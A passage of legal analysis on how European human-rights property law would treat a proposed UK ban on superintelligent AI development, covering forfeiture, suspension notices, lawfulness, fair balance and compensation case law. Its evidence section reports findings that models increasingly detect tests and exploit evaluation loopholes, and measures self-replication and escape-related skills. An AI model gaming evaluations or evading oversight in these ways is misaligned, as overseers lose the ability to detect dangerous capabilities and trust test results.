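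The developer's best answer is that the draft might also prevent a sale. The obvious buyers would be other frontier developers, and selling them the model from London might count as facilitation under clause 7, even if the buyers did all their training abroad. The developer would have to prove that it could not lawfully finish, adapt or sell the model. If a court accepted this, the case would resemble *Papamichalopoulos* more than *Fredin*.

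A ban could also affect contracts. The draft Bill does not cancel any, so a developer that had reserved computing power would keep its rights against the cloud company, although it could no longer use the power for prohibited training. If Parliament added a clause abolishing claims for refunds or breach of contract, the owners of those claims could rely on *Pressos Compania Naviera v. Belgium* (1995), in which the Strasbourg court treated a law that extinguished shipowners' claims for compensation as a deprivation.

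#### Suspension notices and emergency directions

A suspension notice resembles the seizure in *Handyside*, since the owner could use the equipment again when the notice ended. The notice is milder in one respect, because the owner keeps possession of the equipment. On its own, a notice also leaves the owner free to sell it.

But the Home Secretary could combine it with a preservation notice under clause 27, which can forbid a company from disposing of equipment or data that may be relevant to an investigation. A company under both notices could neither use its chips nor sell them. Neither power has a maximum period, and AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. The owner would argue that after several years this amounted to expropriation. The government would point out that both notices must state how long they last, and that the owners in *Papamichalopoulos* had permanently lost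 their land to a naval base.

A court would probably start from control of use and reconsider only if the notices had been in place for a very long time. It could also assess the combined effect under the general rule, as the Strasbourg court did in *Matos e Silva v. Portugal* (1996), where several measures had together restricted what landowners could do. A control of use can still violate the right to property. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), which the guide discusses alongside other controls of use, the authorities kept a man's server for about seven and a half months during a criminal investigation into other people. The court found that they had not struck a fair balance, partly because they could have copied the data and returned the server.

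Emergency directions involve less risk of this kind, because the Home Secretary must review the grounds at least every six months. However, clause 29 also lets the Home Secretary order "such other steps" as they consider necessary and proportionate. A minister might read this as a power to order a model's deletion. The owner could reply that Parliament cannot have meant to include deletion, because it is permanent and a direction lasts only for a limited period. If a court accepted the minister's reading, it should classify a deletion order separately from an order to switch a system off.

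#### Forfeiture and destruction

Convicted companies would struggle to avoid *Handyside* and *AGOSI*. Their best argument is that the principle in *Handyside* concerned items whose use was dangerous, whereas a general-purpose chip is harmless when others use it. That is a good reason to question whether destroying the chip is proportionate, but it is less likely to change the classification, because the guide says the court's constant approach is to treat confiscation as control of use.

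Cloud companies whose chips a convicted developer had rented could rely on *Andonoski* and the later cases. They could also rely on the condition in *AGOSI*, since the draft gives them no hearing. A British court might be able to read a right to a hearing into clause 17 under the Human Rights Act.

The most difficult case is destroying weights when nobody has committed an offence. The government's best argument is that a general ban on dangerous models is a control of use, and that destruction merely enforces it. AGOSI had not been convicted of an offence either. In *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes v. Belgium* (2019), the Strasbourg court classified the compulsory slaughter of infected cattle as a control of use.

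The owner's argument seems stronger. The Belgian farm had broken animal health rules several times, and AGOSI's coins had entered the country illegally. A developer that built its model lawfully before the ban would have done nothing comparable, and no court would have judged the model's use illicit. If every copy were destroyed, the developer would have nothing left to use or sell. But if it could lawfully keep the weights on a server abroad, destroying the British copies would not extinguish the asset.

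#### Transfer to the state

Compulsory transfer to the state is almost certainly a deprivation of property. In *The Holy Monasteries v. Greece* (1994), a law automatically gave the state the use and possession of land held by monasteries, and the court found that this deprived them of the land. A government that nationalised a laboratory's weights or chips would likewise deprive the laboratory of its property.

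The state might instead demand a copy of the weights and let the developer keep its own. The developer would lose exclusive control but could continue to use and license the model. This is closer to *Chassagnou and Others v. France* (1999), in which landowners had to let other people hunt on their land. The court treated the loss of that exclusive right as a control of use. The developer would argue that secret weights are valuable mostly because they are exclusive, so the classification would depend heavily on what the state did with its copy.

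### How much the classification matters

In *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011), Lord Reed said that the importance of classifying an interference with property should not be exaggerated, because the test is in substance the same whichever rule of A1P1 applies. In that case, the UK Supreme Court rejected an A1P1 challenge by employers' insurers to a Scottish Act that let people sue over certain asbestos-related conditions, which meant that they would have to pay more claims.

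The Strasbourg court's practice supports him. It has classified similar measures differently, and sometimes it leaves the classification open. It did so in *Aktiva DOO v. Serbia* (2021) and still found that a confiscation of imported goods was disproportionate. The High Court also left the classification open when it reviewed the forced sale of a broadband company, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), although the trial judge had "a great deal of sympathy" with calling the sale a de facto expropriation.

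Lord Reed's warning is sound for the typical AI case, in which a ban reduces the value of property but leaves it with the owner. An argument that such a ban amounts to expropriation would probably fail, and the owner would do better to argue that the burden is unfair. Classification matters more when the state takes or destroys an asset without compensation, because the government must then overcome the presumption that it should have paid.

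The classification also matters to foreign owners, because only the sentence on deprivation refers to the general principles of international law. AGOSI had argued in the English courts that international law forbids the unjustified confiscation of property belonging to friendly foreigners. Once the Strasbourg court had classified the forfeiture as a control of use, it decided the case without applying that condition. An American developer whose weights a British court forfeited after a conviction would probably be unable to rely on international law either, but it could do so if the state simply took the weights for itself.

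## Whether the ban is clear enough and has safeguards against abuse

An interference with property must be lawful, whichever of the three rules applies. The European Court of Human Rights' guide calls this the first and most important requirement of A1P1. If a measure is unlawful, the court normally finds a violation without asking whether it served a good purpose or struck a fair balance. A government could not justify an unlawful ban by proving that frontier AI is dangerous.

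Owners must be able to find the law, and it must be precise enough for them to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, the likely consequences of their actions. They also need protection against arbitrary decisions, including a reasonable opportunity to contest the measure. An Act of Parliament does not automatically meet these requirements. The UK publishes its Acts and regulations, so the arguments there would be about precision and procedure.

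A ban can be foreseeable in the legal sense even if an owner did not expect it when it bought its chips. According to the guide, a control of use can be lawful even if the law came after the relevant events, as long as the legislature did not pass it to influence the outcome of an individual case. The legislature can also change existing contracts. A developer that invested heavily before anyone proposed a ban would have to raise that point under the fair balance test.

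### Vague wording

The European Court of Human Rights tolerates a good deal of vagueness, especially in security law. A good recent example is *M.S.L., TOV v. Ukraine* (2025). In September 2015 Ukraine froze the assets of M.S.L., a major operator of state lotteries, under a sanctions law that parliament had passed the year before, after Russia occupied Crimea and backed separatists in the east. The law allowed sanctions for a long list of actions, including any that created "obstacles to sustainable economic development".

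The judges thought some of this wording abstract and even ambiguous, but they did not find a violation on that ground. Ukraine faced unprecedented threats that called for a swift response, so general wording was perhaps inevitable. Ukraine lost because of how its officials and courts had applied the law to M.S.L.

The British government could use the first part of this reasoning to defend a law like the ASI Security Bill, since Parliament would be trying to describe systems that do not yet exist. The guide adds that how precise a law must be depends partly on who has to obey it, and that businesses can be expected to take special care over the risks of their work. Frontier developers are few and well advised, and they know their models better than ministers do.

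Even so, the definitions in ControlAI's draft would be hard to apply. The draft defines an ASI system as one that could seriously damage the UK's security by overcoming state authorities, and a developer may not know whether a model can do that until after training and testing. It is also unclear whether the system must be able to overcome all of the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, or only one of them. ControlAI's kill switch amendment uses a different definition, which seems narrower because a system must be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

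In practice, the words "material improvement" would matter more, because work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as facilitating ASI. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence available at the time. But that explanation applies only to clause 13, and the offence in clause 7 uses the same words without defining them. A court would probably apply the same explanation to clause 7, and Parliament could add a line saying that it applies.

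Clause 7 also covers "reckless disregard". Under clause 8, this means creating a substantial risk of developing or facilitating ASI, and either failing to give the risk due consideration or going ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Courts are used to tests of this kind. The attached presumption is more troubling, because the court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work is materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill. Training a model for one purpose can improve its other skills, as the draft recognises elsewhere, so the presumption could apply to a company that only wanted a better coding assistant.

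Breaking the precaution rules that ministers make under clause 13 can also be enough to establish recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The government would say that these rules help developers, because a company that follows them has a good idea of whether it is acting lawfully. However, the draft does not make compliance a defence.

A court would probably not find the whole prohibition too vague to be lawful. The recklessness offence is the part most open to challenge, because it would have to satisfy both A1P1 and Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishment without clear law.

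The main problem with the draft's reliance on ministerial regulations is timing. The offences would begin three months after Royal Assent, but the draft sets no deadline for most of the regulations, so companies could be subject to the ban on developing ASI before ministers have told them which precautions to take. The use of regulations is itself less of a concern, because the Strasbourg court treats published regulations as law, just as it does Acts. The Home Secretary must list the four precursor skills in regulations, but the draft already defines each of them, and both Houses of Parliament must approve any addition. The precaution rules get less scrutiny, since they take effect unless either House objects.

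### A limit on computing power

A limit on computing power would be much clearer. Parliament could forbid anyone to train a model with more than a stated number of calculations, and a developer could work out before starting whether a planned run was legal. The EU's AI Act contains such a figure, although it triggers duties rather than a ban. A general-purpose model is presumed to fall into the Act's highest-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The ASI Security Bill has no such figure. Clause 12 requires suppliers of computing power designated by the Home Secretary to keep registers of their customers, but it does not limit how much computing power anyone may use.

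However, computing power measures danger only indirectly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would gradually let through more capable models. It would also ban some large, harmless models. The owner of a harmless model just over the limit could hardly argue that the law was unclear, but would have a better case that the ban was disproportionate.

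Parliament could combine the two approaches, with a fixed limit for the criminal offence and individual orders for dangerous models below it. This would probably be the safest design under the lawfulness condition, because developers would know in advance what was a crime and a company that received an order would have a reasoned decision to challenge.

### Reasons and a chance to respond

Ukraine lost *M.S.L.* because of how it applied its sanctions law. The decision that froze the company's assets covered 388 people and 105 organisations, some of them armed separatist groups. The reasons listed for M.S.L. were just a provision of the statute, copied out with all its alternative grounds. During the court case, the security service alleged that Russian citizens controlled the company and that it was involved in money laundering, tax evasion and illegal gambling.

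Ukraine's Supreme Court refused to consider whether these allegations justified the sanctions, because it regarded that as a question for the president. It also did not seriously examine why the security service had meanwhile suggested lifting the sanctions. The European Court of Human Rights found the freeze unlawful because the decisions did not let the company learn the essence of the reasons against it, and no court had checked whether the allegations had a solid factual basis. The company's wait of more than six years for a first ruling contributed to a separate violation of its right to an effective remedy.

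M.S.L. claimed about €49 million, mostly for lost profit, but received no money. The breach was procedural, and the Strasbourg court would not speculate about what a proper hearing would have decided.

The same failings can make a measure unlawful in a purely economic dispute. In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (European Court of Human Rights, 2005), the Bulgarian central bank had revoked a bank's licence for insolvency during a banking crisis. It gave no notice, and the banking law barred any court challenge. When the central bank applied to have the company wound up, the first court to hear the case held that it could check only that the licence had been revoked and that the paperwork was in order. The company's representatives in those proceedings depended on the central bank for their positions.

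The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may sometimes have to act without warning. But the banking law ruled out a hearing in every case, urgent or not, and the central bank had restricted this company's operations and appointed an administrator six months earlier. The judges suggested quicker procedures that would still have been fair, such as a confidential hearing, strict time limits, or a provisional suspension while the central bank considered objections. They awarded the company nothing for its financial loss. Bulgaria later lost another case about a bank's licence, *Korporativna Targovska Banka AD v. Bulgaria*, on similar grounds.

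A company also needs reasons that it can act on. The company in *Gospodăria țărănească Chiper Terenti Grigore v. the Republic of Moldova* (2020) ran a quarry. The licensing authority sent it two letters accusing it of breaching three provisions of the mining code, each giving it a month to fix the problem. Neither letter explained what the company had allegedly done, which was to leave 1,400 cubic metres of sand undeclared. When the company failed to comply, the authority revoked its licence, and the appeal courts upheld the decision without considering whether the letters made sense. Prosecutors then disclosed that they had dropped their investigation because they had found that the company declared everything it extracted. The European Court of Human Rights held that the revocation was neither lawful nor fair. It awarded €5,000 for non-financial harm but nothing for lost profit, because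 the company had no evidence of its earlier earnings.

By these standards, the ASI Security Bill is better than the Bulgarian banking law and the Ukrainian decisions. A suspension notice must state its grounds, and an emergency direction must also set out the evidence or assessment the Home Secretary relies on. Nothing in the draft excludes judicial review, so a company could challenge either measure in the High Court. Whether that is enough would depend on whether the judges examined the facts themselves.

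The draft does not require the Home Secretary to hear the company's case, either before acting or soon afterwards, and it creates no appeal or specialist tribunal. This may be acceptable for a first emergency direction, because *Capital Bank* allows for genuine urgency. It is harder to justify for a renewal, since the government will have had up to six months to hear the company. The same objection applies to suspension notices that last a long time.

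Emergency directions can also stop a company that has broken no rule. That alone should not make them unlawful. In *M.S.L.* the Strasbourg court accepted that criminal proceedings alone could not deal with the threats Ukraine faced, and it did not treat the lack of a conviction as a breach. But if a company cannot avoid a shutdown by obeying the law, its only protection is the procedure, so a court would have good reason to examine that procedure closely.

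The Bill's other safeguards do less for lawfulness. Before making the precaution rules, the Home Secretary must publish an assessment of the threats they address and the evidence behind them, and must then review it at least every six months. The assessment would help developers understand the rules, but it need not explain why the Home Secretary has suspended a particular company's work. The six-month limit and the duty to consider less restrictive measures apply only to emergency directions. They give a judge something definite to check, but they matter more for the fair balance test than for lawfulness.

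The forfeiture clause gives owners the least protection. According to the guide, the court in *Markus v. Latvia* (2020) found a confiscation penalty unlawful because the law left its extent unclear and made it compulsory, so the owner could not effectively argue against it. Clause 17 of the draft is narrower, covering only items relevant to the offence, but forfeiture is still compulsory, however harsh the result. A convicted developer could argue only about whether an item was relevant, and an owner who had rented chips to the developer would have no right to argue at all.

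### Officials who break the rules

A clear law does not help the state if officials apply it wrongly. In *Bimer S.A. v. Moldova* (2007), a company with foreign investors ran a duty-free shop and bar on the Romanian border. In 2002 parliament restricted duty-free sales to international airports and aircraft, and the customs authority ordered the shop and bar to close. But the law on foreign investment guaranteed that such companies could keep their customs incentives for ten years after any change in the rules. The Moldovan Court of Appeal held that the closure breached this guarantee. The supreme court overturned that ruling because the company could still trade elsewhere, but it did not reject the lower court's reading of the law.

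The European Court of Human Rights adopted that reading and found the closure unlawful. It awarded €520,000, after both sides had included ten years' lost profit in their calculations. Bimer did far better than M.S.L. or Capital Bank because the closure itself was illegal. Bimer would have kept its shop if officials had followed the law, whereas the other two companies might have been no better off after a fair hearing.

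Developers in Britain could use this reasoning against a minister who exceeded the powers in the ASI Security Bill, for example by suspending a company without reasonable grounds to believe it was likely to break the law. They would find it harder to use against the ban itself, because Parliament can normally override its own earlier promises. But if a government gave AI investors a statutory guarantee of stable rules, a later ban would need to repeal it clearly.

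Bad official conduct can also count under the fair balance test. In *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008), the telecoms regulator gave 91 companies ten days to correct irregularities. Megadat, the country's largest internet provider, had moved its headquarters to another of its offices without updating its licences. It replied in time, but the regulator asked for more information on a Friday and declared the licences invalid the following Monday. Megadat had to close down, while the 59 companies that had ignored the warning only had their licences suspended for three months.

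The European Court of Human Rights left open whether the decision was lawful and found that it was arbitrary, discriminatory and too harsh to strike a fair balance. It postponed the question of compensation. An AI company could make a similar complaint if the Home Secretary shut it down but only warned its rivals for the same conduct. Sir Nicolas Bratza, who presided in both cases, would have preferred to decide *Bimer* on proportionality too.

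### Secret evidence

A government that shut down an AI system on security grounds would probably want to keep some of its evidence secret, and *M.S.L.* suggests that it could. The Ukrainian courts relied partly on a classified document from the security service, and the company's lawyer could see the file only after obtaining security clearance. The Strasbourg court did not object, accepting that in such circumstances the authorities need not disclose every detail as long as the company can learn the essence of the case against it. But an independent body must be able to review the reasons, and the Ukrainian courts had relied on the security service's account of the facts without checking it.

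EU law sets a similar standard. In its 2013 *Kadi II* judgment, which the Strasbourg court cited in *M.S.L.*, the Court of Justice held that judges must verify the facts behind a sanctions decision. Evidence must support at least one reason that would justify the sanctions by itself.

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, British courts can consider sensitive material in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer known as a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests. This procedure would probably meet the requirement for independent review if the judge tested the evidence properly. The company would still need to know enough to instruct its lawyers.

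The ASI Security Bill could make that difficult. Under clause 25, government inspectors can test a company's model without letting the company watch, and ministers may disclose only general conclusions that do not reveal how the tests worked. The secrecy is useful because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. But a company that learns only that its model is too good at hacking cannot easily show that the test was flawed. Clause 29, however, requires an emergency direction to specify the evidence or assessment behind it. A court could reconcile the two clauses by requiring the government to give the company a summary of what the model did and to show the full tests to the judge and a special advocate.

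## The fair balance and the margin of appreciation in Strasbourg

A frontier AI ban that is clear and has proper safeguards must still serve the public interest and strike a fair balance between that interest and the owners' rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the court normally reviews the public interest lightly and the balance in depth, and the balance decides most cases. The judges establish how far the measure restricted the owner and what harm followed, then weigh that harm against the importance of the public interest. The margin of appreciation is the latitude they leave to national authorities.

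### The excessive burden in *Sporrong*

*Case of Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982) is an example of a burden that the European Court of Human Rights found too heavy. In 1956 the Swedish government gave Stockholm five years to expropriate 164 properties, including one belonging to the Sporrong family's estate, to make way for a viaduct and a relief road. It then extended the permit three times. The county had banned construction on the site in 1954. When the government cancelled the permit in 1979, it had been in force for 23 years and the building ban for 25.

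Mrs Lönnroth owned most of another property, which the city wanted for a multi-storey car park. She tried to sell it seven times between 1970 and 1975, and each time the buyers withdrew after consulting the city. She asked the government to lift the permit, but it said it could not do so without the city council's consent.

The court accepted that planning a large city is complex and that Sweden should have a wide margin of appreciation. Sweden lost because its law was inflexible and gave no way to reassess at reasonable intervals whether the city still needed the permits, although the city's plans changed several times. The owners therefore bore "an individual and excessive burden", which Sweden could have justified only by letting them seek shorter time limits or claim compensation. The court did not need to decide whether either owner had lost money, because their legal position was itself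 unbalanced.

The vote on this point was ten to nine, according to the legal database Lexploria. Dissenting judges wrote in a joint opinion that the majority's conclusion did not match the "underlying intention and the real meaning" of the article. But the majority's test has governed property cases ever since, whichever of the three rules applies.

The ASI Security Bill would largely avoid this problem for emergency directions, which need regular renewal, but not for suspension notices, which have no maximum length. The bans in clauses 7 and 14 also have no review date and no procedure for exempting a system that its developer can show to be safe. Parliament could remove much of this objection by adding both.

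*Sporrong* would be more useful against an open-ended moratorium than against a permanent ban. The Stockholm owners suffered largely from not knowing whether the city would ever act, whereas a company facing a permanent ban can at least decide to sell its chips or use them for something else. The court also counted uncertainty against the state in *Zelenchuk and Tsytsyura v. Ukraine* (2018), where Ukraine had introduced a temporary ban on farmland sales and then kept extending it for years. It found a violation, partly because no other Council of Europe state had a similar measure.

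### Alternatives and the public interest in *James*

In *James*, the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's London estate had lost 80 properties under a 1967 Act that let tenants with long leases buy their houses, and they challenged the Act. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that national authorities know their own society better than international judges do, so it would respect a legislature's view of the public interest unless that view was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

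The landlords denied that the old system was unfair. The British government admitted that opinion was divided, and an official paper of 1962 had disagreed with the view behind the Act. The court thought the landlords' position was not groundless, but that there was sufficient evidence for the opposite view. It also rejected their claim that the Labour government had acted only to win votes, because people had debated leasehold reform for almost a century and Parliament had heard and rejected the main criticisms.

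An AI developer would probably do no better by alleging a hidden motive, for example that ministers really wanted to protect jobs from automation. According to the guide, such arguments seldom succeed. A measure need only serve some public interest, even one the government did not mention, and the judges have occasionally identified one themselves.

The landlords also argued that Parliament could take their houses only if nothing less drastic would work, but the court refused to read a test of strict necessity into A1P1. An available alternative is one factor in deciding whether the chosen means are reasonable and suited to the aim, but it does not by itself defeat the measure. The landlords lost even though, as they pointed out, other democracies had no equivalent law. However, they had received some compensation, so *James* does not settle whether a state may take property without paying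 anything.

Developers would propose alternatives to a ban, such as licences, compulsory testing or a rule against releasing dangerous models. Under *James*, a government would not have to prove that each of these would fail, but its case would be weaker if it had never considered them. In *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), the authorities auctioned an oil company's main production subsidiary to collect tax debts, and the court criticised them for not seriously examining other options. Suspension notices under the draft Bill would be easier to defend if the Home Secretary had to consider less restrictive measures first, as with emergency directions.

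### What widens the margin

The margin is wide for laws on social and economic policy, town planning, disease control and national security. Environmental protection carries particular weight. In *Hamer v. Belgium* (2007), about a holiday home built without permission in a woodland area, the court said that economic considerations and even property rights should not take precedence over protecting the environment, especially where the state had legislated on the subject. A government would argue that this applies even more strongly to preventing a disaster that could kill many people. The comparison is fair on the importance of the aim, but Mrs Hamer's house had been illegal from the start, whereas existing AI laboratories are lawful.

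A general law that Parliament has debated thoroughly is also easier to defend. The best authority is a free speech case, *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), in which the Grand Chamber narrowly upheld a ban on political advertising on television. It gave considerable weight to the detailed scrutiny the ban had received from Parliament and the British courts. It also accepted that a general rule can be legitimate even if it produces some hard cases, and said that the more convincing the reasons for the rule, the less its effect in a particular case matters. A frontier AI ban would benefit from this reasoning if it followed committee hearings and a published assessment, but not if it were rushed through in a few days.

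International agreement also strengthens a state's case. In *The J. Paul Getty Trust and Others v. Italy* (2024), about an ancient bronze statue in an American museum, the strong consensus on returning unlawfully exported cultural objects counted in Italy's favour. A British ban adopted under a worldwide treaty would therefore be easier to defend than one adopted alone. For now a government could cite only the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires its parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. The convention covers uses and largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available, so it gives limited support to a ban on development.

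It also normally favours the state if the measure is temporary or the people affected receive financial help. In *Scheffer and Others v. Slovakia* (2025), gyms, restaurants and shops complained to the European Court of Human Rights about closures during the Covid pandemic and lost. The Court said that public money the businesses had received was directly linked to whether the closures were proportionate. Grants for retraining staff or converting data centres would presumably count in the same way.

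### What narrows the margin

A measure is more vulnerable if it singles out particular owners. In *Hentrich v. France* (1994), the tax authorities could compulsorily buy land when they thought the declared price was too low. They used this power against only some buyers, and Mrs Hentrich had no effective way to contest their decision. The court found a violation.

A frontier AI ban would directly affect only a few companies, but that would not necessarily mean Parliament had singled them out. In *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018), the state temporarily stopped a company from collecting young mussels in Castlemaine harbour after the Court of Justice found that Ireland had not carried out the environmental assessments required by EU law. According to the judgment on lagen.nu, the company accepted the environmental aim but objected to how the state pursued it. The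 company said that businesses in its harbour had suffered uniquely because they could not get young mussels elsewhere, and that it had lost all its 2010 profits. The Strasbourg court found no violation, as Irish Legal News' *ECtHR* reported.

A law that applies to every model above a stated level of capability would likewise be general, even if only three companies could build one. A company would have a more serious complaint of being singled out if a suspension notice were addressed to it alone, or if a definition were drawn to cover its model and exclude a rival's.

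A failure to give reasons also counts against the state. In *Rosenzweig and Bonded Warehouses Ltd. v. Poland* (2005), the authorities annulled a business licence without giving any public interest reason in their decisions, and the interference was one of the few to fail at the public interest stage. Haste can also count against the state, as in *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), where a shopkeeper lost his tobacco licence after a series of rapid changes in the law. A developer facing the draft Bill would point to its start date, three months after Royal Assent, as evidence of haste.

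Developers might also allege inconsistency, because the government said in September 2026 that a ban was not the right approach. This is unlikely to help them much, since governments may change policy when the evidence or the political majority changes. The inconsistency in *Megadat* was that the regulator treated companies in similar positions differently at the same time. The argument would be stronger if a ban stopped private laboratories from doing work that the state continued in its own, without explaining why the state's work was safer.

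### Precaution and the duty to protect life

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so a government would want to rely on the precautionary principle. InforMEA's *Giacomelli v. Italy*, an entry in a database of environmental law, includes the standard definition from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Owners could argue from the words "cost-effective" that cost limits what precaution can justify.

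The Strasbourg court has used precaution mainly in cases brought by people who said the state had done too little to protect them. Article 2 of the Convention, the right to life, requires states to take appropriate steps against dangerous activities, including private ones. *Öneryıldız* was also an Article 2 case. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip destroyed a home built without permission and killed members of the owner's family, after experts had warned the authorities of the danger.

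The most important recent example is *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades criminal groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in an area around Naples and Caserta where 2.9 million people live. Italy did not dispute that the toxic substances were dangerous, but said nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The European Court of Human Rights held that this uncertainty did not remove the state's duty to protect life, because an important part of that duty is to find out how serious a risk is. Otherwise a state could avoid its duty by failing to investigate.

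A government could use this reasoning to argue that it need not wait for proof before acting on AI. Owners could fairly reply that in Italy the authorities had known about the general danger since the 1990s and the uncertainty was about who had been harmed, whereas experts disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic danger at all. Article 2 also requires the risk to be "real and imminent", which means a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close in both place and time. The risk from a system that nobody has built yet would be hard to fit into that definition.

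The remedy in *Cannavacciuolo* also falls well short of a general prohibition. Italy first had to assess the pollution comprehensively and then manage any risks it found. For AI, this supports compulsory testing and monitoring more directly than a ban. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that the judgment came after decades of state inaction and describes it as an extension of existing doctrine. She contrasts it with the court's deference in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a Swiss climate case. The climate case is probably the closer comparison for AI, because the harm from AI would also be worldwide and much of it lies in the future.

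However, a government does not have to show that Article 2 requires a ban to justify one under A1P1. Under both articles, the choice of means belongs mainly to the state. In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), people living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its operating licence. The court found that they had not shown an imminent danger, and added that how best to regulate nuclear power was a policy decision for each state to take through its democratic processes. By the same reasoning, a parliament should generally be free to prohibit an activity that carries a disputed risk of catastrophe.

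*James* is only a limited guide to cases about contested science. The dispute there was about fairness, on which a court has little to test, whereas a prediction about AI rests on evidence that judges can examine. Weak evidence may also be enough to show a legitimate aim but still reduce the weight of the state's interest in the fair balance.

### The evidence on AI risk

In *James* the court said it must inquire into the facts on which the national authorities had acted. A government should therefore gather and publish its evidence before Parliament votes rather than after a company sues.

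A government defending the ban would probably start with the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which meant dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It also said that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

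The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills the draft Bill would restrict. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. On tests of the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

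Owners could quote the same documents. The 2026 international report concluded that the systems it examined lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and the 2025 edition described expert opinion on that risk as ranging from implausible to likely. The AI Security Institute thought the models it had tested were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions. Owners could also cite *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should become more resilient to misuse and accidents instead of trying to restrict who can develop AI.

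The owners' reassuring findings come from models since replaced by more capable ones, so a court would want newer tests. The weakness in the government's figures is that they measure skills, and whether those skills would lead to a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Disagreement among experts helps the government on the public interest question, because *James* requires only enough evidence to make the government's view reasonable.

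Owners would have a stronger argument if they questioned what the ban would achieve. The court said in *James* that a measure must be appropriate for its aim, and a ban in one country would leave companies free to build the same systems elsewhere. The government could reply that a national ban still reduces the number of developers and makes an international agreement easier to negotiate. That reply is plausible but depends on a political forecast. It would be stronger if other countries were already negotiating.

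### Does the margin leave owners enough protection?

Critics can fairly say that the public interest requirement protects owners very little. The guide lists only a handful of cases in which a state failed to meet it. The problem may be worse for AI, because the less anyone knows about a risk, the harder it is to show that a government's fear of it is manifestly unreasonable. That uncertainty would help the state in court, though it might also have made the state hesitate before destroying valuable property.

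The usual reply is subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities decide first and the Strasbourg court supervises them. Protocol No. 15, in force since 2021, added the principle to the Convention's preamble. Judges in Strasbourg are not well placed to estimate the danger of a new technology or decide how much risk a country should accept. Elected politicians can be held responsible for that decision and can reverse it.

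This answer is good for a British company but less complete for an American developer with no vote in Britain. In *James*, the court acknowledged that foreigners are more vulnerable to domestic legislation because they generally play no part in electing the legislature.

Subsidiarity also places duties on national authorities, which must give full effect to Convention rights. In *Paulet v. the United Kingdom* (2014), a man had found work using a false passport, and the British courts confiscated all his savings from it. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the British courts had not considered whether the confiscation struck a fair balance. The draft Bill's compulsory forfeiture clause risks the same violation because it leaves judges no room to consider fair balance.

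## When closing a business without compensation breaches the Convention

A frontier AI ban would mostly control how owners use their property rather than take it from them, so a court would not presume that the government should have paid compensation. Owners have still won several cases in which a state closed a lawful trade without compensation, but states have won others on facts that look similar. The result of a claim could therefore depend on which cases the court thought it resembled.

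### Gambling in Ukraine

The best comparison for a sudden ban is *Svit Rozvag, TOV and Others v. Ukraine* (2019). In December 2008 the Ukrainian government proposed stricter gambling rules that would have let operators keep their licences and given them a year to comply. In March 2009 two members of parliament proposed a complete ban instead, starting the following January. On 7 May a fire at a gambling hall in Dnipro killed nine people. The finance ministry suspended every gambling licence in the country the next day, and parliament passed the ban a week later. The president vetoed it, partly because it offered nothing to businesses that had already paid for licences and rent. Parliament overrode the veto, and the ban took effect on 25 June.

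Three licence holders complained to Strasbourg. Svit Rozvag ran at least fifteen gambling sites in Kharkiv, Nataliya Stanko was a sole trader, and Igro-Bet had bought a licence but not yet opened. Each had paid the state about €150,000 in advance to cover five years. One Ukrainian court ordered a partial refund for Igro-Bet, but a higher court quashed the order. Svit Rozvag and Stanko lost at every level, mainly because parliament had acted lawfully and the ban did not provide for compensation.

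The government told the European Court of Human Rights that a fifth of adults gambled, that about 60% of the market was unlicensed, and that at least three quarters of gamblers were students or schoolchildren. It also argued that anyone who goes into business accepts risk. The judges agreed that the ban served legitimate aims, and said that whether Ukraine should allow gambling was not their concern. They found a violation because of how Ukraine had introduced the ban:

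- Under the old law, the state could revoke a licence only on a few grounds, none of which applied. The owners could expect to trade until their licences ran out, or at least to get something back for the unused time.
- Nobody had accused them of wrongdoing.
- Parliament gave no reasons for choosing a total ban over milder options or, more importantly, for introducing it so quickly.
- The forty days between the vote and the start of the ban were too short, and for most of that time the licences were already suspended.
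- Ukraine paid nothing, not even a refund of the licence fees.

The government's earlier proposal made things worse, because it may have led operators to invest more in order to meet the new rules.

The court awarded €300,000 to Svit Rozvag, which had claimed about €3.2 million. It explained that the violation lay in how Ukraine had introduced the ban, especially the lack of a meaningful transition, so the state did not have to compensate for every loss. Stanko received €58,500 and Igro-Bet €135,000.

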